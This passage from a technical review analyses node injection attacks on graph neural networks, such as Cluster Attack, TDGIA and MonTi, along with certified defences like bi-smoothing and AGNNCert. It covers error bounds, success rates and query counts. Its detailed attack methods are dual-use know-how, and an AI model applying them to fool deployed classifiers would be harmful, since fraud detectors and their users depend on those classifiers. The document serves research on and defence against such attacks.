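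The clipped loss from the previous section makes this prediction less reliable for easy victims. Once a victim has the label the attacker wants, its loss is zero and no further flip can lower it, so the search keeps whatever random values remain. Two easy victims can end up with very different vectors even if one injected node could change both victims' labels.

### The error bound

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much this method can lose compared with the best attack under the same rules. Let xᵢ* be the best injected features against victim i alone, and let ℓᵢ(x) be that victim's loss when its injected neighbour has features x. The proof assumes constants m and M for which

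$$m\|x-x_i^*\|^2\le \ell_i(x)-\ell_i(x_i^*)\le M\|x-x_i^*\|^2$$

holds for every victim. Then

$$L_{\text{cluster}}-L_{\text{best}}\le (M-m)\,D$$

The bound comes from comparing both attacks with an ideal in which every victim has its own best features. Clustering's loss exceeds the ideal loss by at most MD. Any permitted attack must give all victims in a group the same injected neighbour, so its total squared distance from the ideal is at least D, and its loss exceeds the ideal by at least mD. Subtracting gives the bound. In the four-victim example, with m = 1 and M = 3, clustering's loss could exceed that of the best permitted attack by at most 0.16.

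The bound is probably weak in practice. If two different feature vectors both give a victim the wanted label, both have zero loss, so the left-hand inequality forces m to be zero and the bound becomes MD. M can also be very large. Just outside the region where the label changes, the loss rises roughly in proportion to distance, so if xᵢ* lies close to the edge of that region, M must be large to keep M times the squared distance above the loss.

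The proof also omits some of the ways an injected node affects its victims. It sets λ to zero and treats each victim's loss as a function of its injected neighbour's features alone. But in a two-layer model, the injected node also averages in the other victims of its group. In the toy graph, adding a second victim to the group raised the threshold for changing v from 4.33 to 5.86, although the injected node's features played the same role in both cases. The omitted effect therefore depends on the grouping, which the method is meant to choose.

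The bound also assumes exact feature searches and an optimal clustering, but the attack has limited queries and K-means can stop at a suboptimal grouping. In addition, the bound limits the loss rather than the number of changed labels. If ten victims each fall just short of the decision boundary, their total loss is very small, but none of their labels have changed.

### Success rates on four graphs

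Wang and colleagues ran each setting 100 times with four injected nodes and randomly drawn victims. On Cora and Citeseer, an attack succeeded only if the model gave the victim the wrong label the attacker had chosen. The table gives the share of victims for which this happened.

| Graph | Victims | Cluster Attack | Nettack, adding nodes one by one | Nettack | Fake Node Attack | G-NIA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
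| Cora | 3 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 | – | 0.07 |
| Cora | 5 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.58 | – | 0.08 |
| Cora | 7 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.54 | – | 0.04 |
| Cora | 10 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.52 | – | 0.05 |
| Citeseer | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Citeseer | 5 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Citeseer | 7 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Citeseer | 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

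With ten victims, the attack adds ten edges, about 0.18% of Cora's 5,429, and changes 7.2 of the ten labels on average. An average victim has about four edges, so its one new edge is proportionally a much larger change.

With three victims and four injected nodes, each victim can have its own injected node. The rates of 0.99 and 1.00 therefore show how effective one edge is when the attacker fits the injected node's features to a single victim, and they can be explained without grouping. Grouping starts to matter at five victims, because at least two must share an injected node.

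Cluster Attack's lead also shrinks as more victims share an injected node. On Cora, it falls from 0.31 over the best rival with three victims to 0.02 with ten. Each rate for ten victims averages 1,000 outcomes, so the 0.02 lead is about one standard error if the outcomes are independent. The evidence that Cluster Attack beats the adapted Nettack with ten victims is therefore weak.

The attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Fake Node Attack and G-NIA assume knowledge of the model, while Cluster Attack has to query it. Wang and colleagues took the G-NIA figures from published results, so differences in setup could affect the comparison with G-NIA.

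On two larger graphs, they compared Cluster Attack with TDGIA and counted any change of label as a success.

| Graph | Victims | Cluster Attack | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | 12 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 16 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Reddit | 12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Reddit | 16 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) designed *TDGIA* for a different situation, where the attacker sees the whole graph, plans on a substitute model and makes no queries. The attacker may inject 500 nodes with up to 100 edges each. On ogbn-arxiv, that is about one edge for each of the 48,603 test nodes, close to Cluster Attack's ratio, but TDGIA can skip the hard targets and put more edges on the easy ones. Zou and colleagues found that this nearly doubled the damage compared with spreading the edges evenly. If TDGIA has to give each of 12 fixed victims one edge, it loses most of that advantage.

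Cluster Attack used many queries. Under Wang and colleagues' formulas, it can make up to 56,000 for 12 victims on ogbn-arxiv and 21,000 on Reddit, and up to 51,828 for ten victims on Citeseer. They describe the number of queries as small, and found that the attack still worked well on Cora and Citeseer with 40% of the default number, which on Cora is about 8,000 queries to change about seven labels.

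### Victim degree and the number of injected nodes

Victims with more edges were generally harder to change, as in the toy graph. TDGIA prefers targets with few edges for this reason. It ranks them by combining the GCN weight from the previous section with 1/d_v, where d_v is the victim's degree. This second term is the approximate weight of one neighbour in a model that takes an unweighted mean over neighbours.

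The average degree is about 14 on ogbn-arxiv and about 100 on this Reddit graph. This increase divides the GCN weight by about 2.7 and the plain-mean weight by about 7. The smaller weights are a likely reason success dropped from 0.67 to 0.15, though the attacker also had fewer than half as many queries on Reddit.

Adding injected nodes raised the success rate while the number of victims stayed at ten. The one-edge rule also keeps the number of new edges at ten, so this result separates the effect of more nodes from the effect of more edges, which increased together in the NIPA experiments. Under these rules, an attack does more harm when its edges are spread over more injected nodes.

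Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller groups contain victims with more similar vulnerabilities, so that each injected node has to compromise less. The toy graph shows another likely reason. Suppose ten victims like v, far apart from each other, share the injected nodes equally. If g victims share one, each changes class when

$$t>\frac{15g+11}{g+5}$$

| Injected nodes | Victims per injected node | New edges in total | Threshold for t |
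|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 4.3 |

These victims all need the same feature, so the attacker does not have to compromise between them. The threshold falls because an injected node with fewer edges averages in fewer clean neighbours.

### What the experiments isolate

The experiments vary the numbers of victims, injected nodes and queries, the penalty λ, and the grouping method. Of the three constraints, only the protection of neighbours changes between runs, and the success rates above come from runs without it.

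Wang and colleagues never lift the ban on links between injected nodes or allow a second edge per victim, so their results don't show how much either rule weakens the attack. They also don't run a detector, so their reason for the ban is untested. Some evidence supports giving each injected node only a few edges. Zou and colleagues report that most defences in the KDD Cup 2020 competition removed nodes whose degree approached the limit of 100, and they lowered their own limit to 88 to avoid this. Such a filter wouldn't catch an injected node with two or three edges.

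Measuring how much the first two rules limit an attacker would be hard with Cluster Attack, because the method depends on them. If a victim could have two injected neighbours, the groups would overlap and K-means would no longer describe the choice of edges. If injected nodes could link to each other, the attacker would need a separate way to choose those links. The test with MonTi proposed earlier would avoid this problem.

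In one experiment, replacing the adversarial vulnerabilities with random vectors lowered the success rate on Cora from 0.72 to 0.62 with ten victims. The vulnerabilities determine both the groups and the injected nodes' starting features, so the drop can't all be attributed to worse grouping. Keeping the groups and randomising only the starting features would separate the two effects. The rate of 0.62 also suggests that the later search for features accounts for most of the attack's success.

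### How later attacks treat the same rules

Later papers have kept parts of this threat model, but the examples here don't keep all three constraints.

| Attack | Links between injected nodes | New edges per victim | Neighbours' labels | What guides the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster Attack (2022) | Forbidden | Exactly one | Protected if λ is above zero | Queries |
| MonTi (2025) | Allowed | No separate cap | Not protected | Substitute model |
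| QUGIA (2025) | Not used | No separate cap | Attacked as well | Queries |
| *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) | No stated ban | No separate cap | Not protected | Substitute model |
| TIRBA (2026) | Forbidden | One in the main comparison | Not protected | Queries |

In the published Cluster Attack algorithm, the clustering determines all the edges at once, and groups can differ in size. The rule fixes the number of edges at each victim. Choi and colleagues, who introduced MonTi, instead describe the attack as adding nodes one after another, each with a fixed number of edges.

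On fraud graphs, they also ran a version of Cluster Attack that made no queries to the attacked model. On GossipCop-S, it raised GraphSAGE's misclassification rate from 26.0% to 39.9% but lowered a GCN's from 46.7% to 43.7%. These results suggest that the method doesn't carry over well to dense fraud graphs, but they are weak evidence of how it would do with its usual queries.

Liu and colleagues write that query-based attacks, including Cluster Attack and G²A2C (introduced earlier as GA2C), remain vulnerable to defences based on homophily. This is plausible for Cluster Attack, which doesn't require injected nodes to resemble their victims, but they didn't test it. They did test G²A2C, with mixed results. With 5% injected nodes, the defended models scored higher than the undefended ones on Cora (0.982 against 0.953) but lower on ogbn-arxiv (0.873 against 0.903).

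*Navigating the Black Box* replaces queries with knowledge of the true labels of a small part of the test set, which its attacker uses to train a substitute model. *PEANUT* (2026) avoids both substitute models and repeated queries by using the final numerical representations of the nodes, which may be harder for an outsider to obtain than predicted scores. The earlier *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* (2024) also reformulates the injection problem, in terms of how labels spread along edges.

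TIRBA, by Lan and Yuan, has the edge rules closest to Cluster Attack's. It attacks one target at a time, so it has no groups to choose. Unlike Cluster Attack, it also limits the number of active features. Against a GCN on Cora, one injected node with one edge raised the misclassification rate from 19.8% to 63.8%. Cluster Attack reached 99% on the same model and dataset, with three victims and enough injected nodes for each to have its own. The feature limit may explain part of this gap, but the two attacks also search differently, and Lan and Yuan didn't include Cluster Attack in their comparison.

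## What can be proved about attacks that stay within a budget

A model that withstands an attack may have faced a weak one. In *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the HAO attack with ten injected nodes reduced the accuracy of an undefended GCN on Cora-ML only from 81.6% to 81.5%. Other attacks fool a GCN easily, so this small drop suggests that the attack was weak rather than that the model is robust.

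A certificate is a proof that no graph in the perturbation set changes a given prediction, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Failed attacks can't prove this, because there are too many possible graphs to test. On Cora, one injected node with five edges can attach to the graph in more than a quadrillion ways, not counting the choice of features. Cluster Attack makes about 20,000 queries, which cover almost none of them.

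A robustness guarantee has to include the attacker's budget, because enough injected nodes can usually outweigh a victim's real neighbours if the model relies on edges. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* allows at most ρ injected nodes with at most τ edges each. The injected nodes can have any features, including the extreme values that made one edge enough in the toy graph.

### Voting on thinned copies of the graph

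Bi-smoothing works with almost any GNN. It makes 100,000 random copies of the graph, deleting each edge with probability p_e and each node with probability p_n. A deleted node loses all its edges but stays in the copy, so the model can still classify it from its own features. The model classifies the victim in every copy, and the defence gives it the most common label.

The same random deletion applies to the injected nodes. In any copy where they have all lost their edges, the model gives the victim the same label it would have without the attack, whatever features the injected nodes have. The proof therefore only needs to bound how often an injected node keeps an edge.

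Suppose three injected nodes each have one edge, to the victim, and the defence deletes each of them with probability 0.9. For simplicity, assume that it keeps the victim and deletes no edges separately. The chance that at least one injected node survives is

$$1-0.9^3=0.271$$

At worst, the attack turns every vote in those copies from right to wrong. A class with more than 77.1% of the votes on the clean graph keeps more than half after the attack, so with two classes its majority can't flip.

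If the defence also deletes edges with probability 0.5, an injected node reaches the victim in 5% of copies. The chance that at least one reaches the victim drops to 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, and the threshold falls to 64.3%.

These thresholds are sufficient but higher than necessary. Injected nodes are deleted independently of the other deletions, so the attacker can't make them survive only in the copies that would have voted correctly. In the first example, a class with a clean vote share of p_A keeps at least 0.729p_A, which is a majority if p_A exceeds 68.6%. With edge deletion, the threshold is 58.3%.

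Lai and colleagues prove the general version. Let p̃ be a lower bound on the probability that every injected node loses all its edges, and let p_B be the runner-up's vote share. The attack can reduce the winner's share to p̃p_A at worst and raise the runner-up's to p̃p_B + 1 − p̃. The prediction therefore can't change if

$$\tilde p\,(p_A-p_B+1)>1$$

Even a unanimous vote gives a guarantee only if p̃ is above one half. Because the defence only samples the copies, it uses a cautious estimate of each class's share of the vote and abstains when the two leading classes are too close. The guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

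### What a higher degree cap costs

For ρ injected nodes with τ edges each, the probability is

$$\tilde p=\big[p_n+(1-p_n)(p_e+p_n-p_ep_n)^{\tau}\big]^{\rho}$$

The bracketed term describes one injected node. The defence must either delete the node itself or remove each of its τ edges, by deleting the edge or the node at its other end. The next table gives the largest ρ that a unanimous vote can withstand.

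| Edges per injected node, τ | Deleting nodes and edges, both with probability 0.9 | Deleting only edges, with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 692 | 6 |
| 5 | 141 | 1 |
| 10 | 72 | 0 |
| 50 | 17 | 0 |
| No limit | 6 | 0 |

Raising the degree cap from five to ten roughly halves the number of injected nodes the guarantee can cover. Node deletion still gives some protection without a degree cap, because it removes all of a node's edges at once. An earlier method, sparsity-aware smoothing, deletes only edges, and its guarantee covers six new edges in total.

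Cluster Attack usually injects four nodes to attack ten victims, which is within these limits because each injected node can have at most ten edges. SEGIA injects 2,099 single-edge nodes, three times the limit in the first row. On GossipCop-S, MonTi injects an average of 52 nodes with about 45 edges each, while the formula allows 18 nodes at that degree. The limits don't grow with the graph, so 141 injected nodes are about 5% of Cora-ML but a negligible share of a graph with millions of nodes.

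### Certified accuracy and its price

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions the certificate covers. Lai and colleagues report these results for evasion attacks on a GCN with bi-smoothing, choosing the best deletion probabilities they tried:

| Graph | τ | Clean accuracy | ρ = 3 | ρ = 5 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 5 | 73.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 72.9% |
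| Cora-ML | 10 | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| Citeseer | 5 | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Citeseer | 10 | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

Sparsity-aware smoothing certified no nodes at ρ = 3, but its clean accuracy was about seven points higher than bi-smoothing's on Cora-ML (at 80.9%) and three points higher on Citeseer (at 70.5%).

Certified accuracy hardly falls as ρ rises, but this is less encouraging than it looks, because the model usually classifies the victim without any of its edges. The defence deletes the victim as often as any other node. With both deletion probabilities at 0.9, a victim with four edges keeps at least one of them in only about 0.4% of copies. In the rest, the trained model has only the victim's own features, so it gives the same label every time. Whenever p_n is above one half, the votes from copies without edges form a majority, and the final label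 is the one the GNN gives the victim without edges.

The smoothed model still uses edges during training, which may be how it can beat a network that never uses them. Lai and colleagues rule out settings where it doesn't. But the guarantee is strong largely because the model ignores the victim's edges at prediction time. It would also ignore them if they had changed the victim's true class, which is the over-robustness described earlier.

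Against poisoning, the defence trains a new model on every copy, so it uses only 1,000 copies. In the stronger of two variants, models abstain whenever the victim has no edges, which makes the votes depend on the graph. The proof for this variant also needs a local budget, because it assumes the attacker adds no more edges to a node than the node already had. On Cora-ML with τ = 5, clean accuracy was 81.9%, and certified accuracy was 66.6% at ρ = 3 and 55.4% at ρ = 10. The smaller sample also weakens these guarantees, so they don't isolate the effect of using edges.

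A certificate can greatly underestimate a model's accuracy under an actual attack. With one setting of this variant, certified accuracy at ten injected nodes was 53.3%, but accuracy under the HAO attack was 77.8%. At 50 injected nodes, the figures were 2.1% and 76.2%. Accuracy under the worst possible attack is somewhere between the two, since it can't be lower than the certified accuracy or higher than the accuracy under HAO.

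### Many victims, one attacked graph

The bi-smoothing certificate applies to one victim at a time, as if the attacker could build a different graph for each. It also treats any surviving edge of an injected node as harmful, even if the edge is far from the victim. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same voting scheme but drops both assumptions.

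In a two-layer GNN, only routes of one or two edges matter. Let s = (1 − p_e)(1 − p_n), the chance that a one-edge route survives. If a victim has a one-edge routes and b two-edge routes from injected nodes, the chance that any of them survives is at most

$$1-(1-s)^a(1-s^2)^b$$

The three-node example has a = 3 and b = 0, which gives the 0.271 and 0.143 calculated above. A victim is safe if this bound is less than half the winner's lead in the vote.

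The next step is to find the single attacked graph, within the limits ρ and τ, that leaves the most victims without this protection. Solving this exactly is too slow for large budgets, so Lai and colleagues allow fractions of edges, which turns the problem into a linear program. This can only overestimate the damage, so the guarantee remains valid. With 140 injected nodes, solving the linear program took about a minute.

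They tested it on sets of 100 correctly classified victims. These are the shares certified on Cora-ML with τ = 6, p_e = 0.7 and p_n = 0.9:

| Injected nodes | One victim at a time | Collective |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 92.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 83.6% |
| 100 | 0% | 68.6% |
| 140 | 0% | 56.4% |

The sudden drop in the middle column occurs because p̃ must exceed one half, and here it does not beyond 41 injected nodes. At small budgets the collective certificate does worse because of the fractions, but a defender can compute both certificates from the same votes and use whichever is better.

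The collective guarantee gives a minimum number of safe predictions but does not identify them. Even if at least 56 of 100 predictions are safe, an attacker targeting one particular victim may still succeed. To cover Cluster Attack, the certificate would have to use the attack's chosen victims as its target set.

### Guarantees without random sampling

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) replaces random deletion with a fixed division of the graph. A hash function, which turns a node's number into a seemingly random but repeatable value, assigns parts of the graph to T subgraphs. The GNN classifies the victim in each subgraph, and a majority vote decides the label. The guarantee holds with certainty because the method uses no random sampling.

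In the edge-based version, each edge belongs to one subgraph, so a new edge can change at most one vote, but an injected node with 50 edges might change 50. The node-based version avoids this by splitting every edge into two directed edges and putting all edges that leave a given node into the same subgraph. An injected node can then send its features to others in only one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote however many edges it has. If 80 of 100 subgraphs vote for one class and 20 for another, 29 injected nodes cannot change the majority vote.

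Li and Wang found that with τ = 5 the node-based version certified many more nodes than bi-smoothing, while the edge-based version did about as well as bi-smoothing. Certifying Pubmed took 43 seconds, compared with nearly 17 hours for bi-smoothing, although an undefended GCN classified the nodes in 0.02 seconds. Clean accuracy fell from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 82% on Pubmed.

They report certified accuracy of about 70% against 200 changes, which requires at least 400 subgraphs. With that many subgraphs, most votes do not depend on the victim's edges, as with bi-smoothing. If a victim has four edges, they appear in at most four subgraphs, so at least 396 votes depend only on the victim's own features. These votes agree because the same trained GNN produces them all from the same features.

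*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to poisoning by training a separate model on each subgraph. With 50 models, the guarantee covers up to 25 injected nodes of any degree. At τ = 5, the node-based version certified more than either variant of bi-smoothing. However, the proof assumes the attacker adds no labelled training nodes, so it doesn't cover NIPA, which labels its injected nodes. The 2026 certificate against label and structure poisoning mentioned earlier allows changed training labels.

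### Whether the other two rules would strengthen the proof

All four certificates allow links between injected nodes, so they also hold for attackers who are forbidden to use such links. Forbidding them would make little difference to most of the proofs. In bi-smoothing, a link between two injected nodes counts toward the degree caps of both, which leaves the attacker with fewer edges in total. The worst case in the formula therefore has no such links, and the ban wouldn't change it.

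The node-based certificates count injected nodes regardless of their edges, so their bounds would stay the same if links between injected nodes were forbidden. The edge-based bounds would also stay the same, because those certificates count edges regardless of where they lead. In *AGNNCert*, a relay through a second injected node works only if the hash function puts both nodes in the same subgraph.

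Only the collective certificate models links between injected nodes separately. Banning these links, by setting their block of the adjacency matrix to zero, could tighten the certificate, though probably only slightly in the exact calculation. With the settings in the table, a link between two injected nodes uses up two possible edges to victims, each with a 3% chance of surviving, and creates at most ten two-edge routes, each with a 0.09% chance of surviving. The ban might tighten the linear program more, because fractional edges can exaggerate the value of relays, but Lai and colleagues did not test this.

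Requiring the attacker to leave the neighbours' predicted labels unchanged only removes graphs from the perturbation set, so a certificate that ignores this rule still holds. In the same way, a certificate that allows arbitrary features also covers attackers with a feature budget. Using the rule to prove more would be difficult, because the permitted graphs would depend on the model's predictions for the neighbours. Cluster Attack applies the rule only as a penalty, which does not shrink the perturbation set. If a certificate also covers the neighbours' predictions, no attack within the budget can change them, so the rule excludes none of those attacks.
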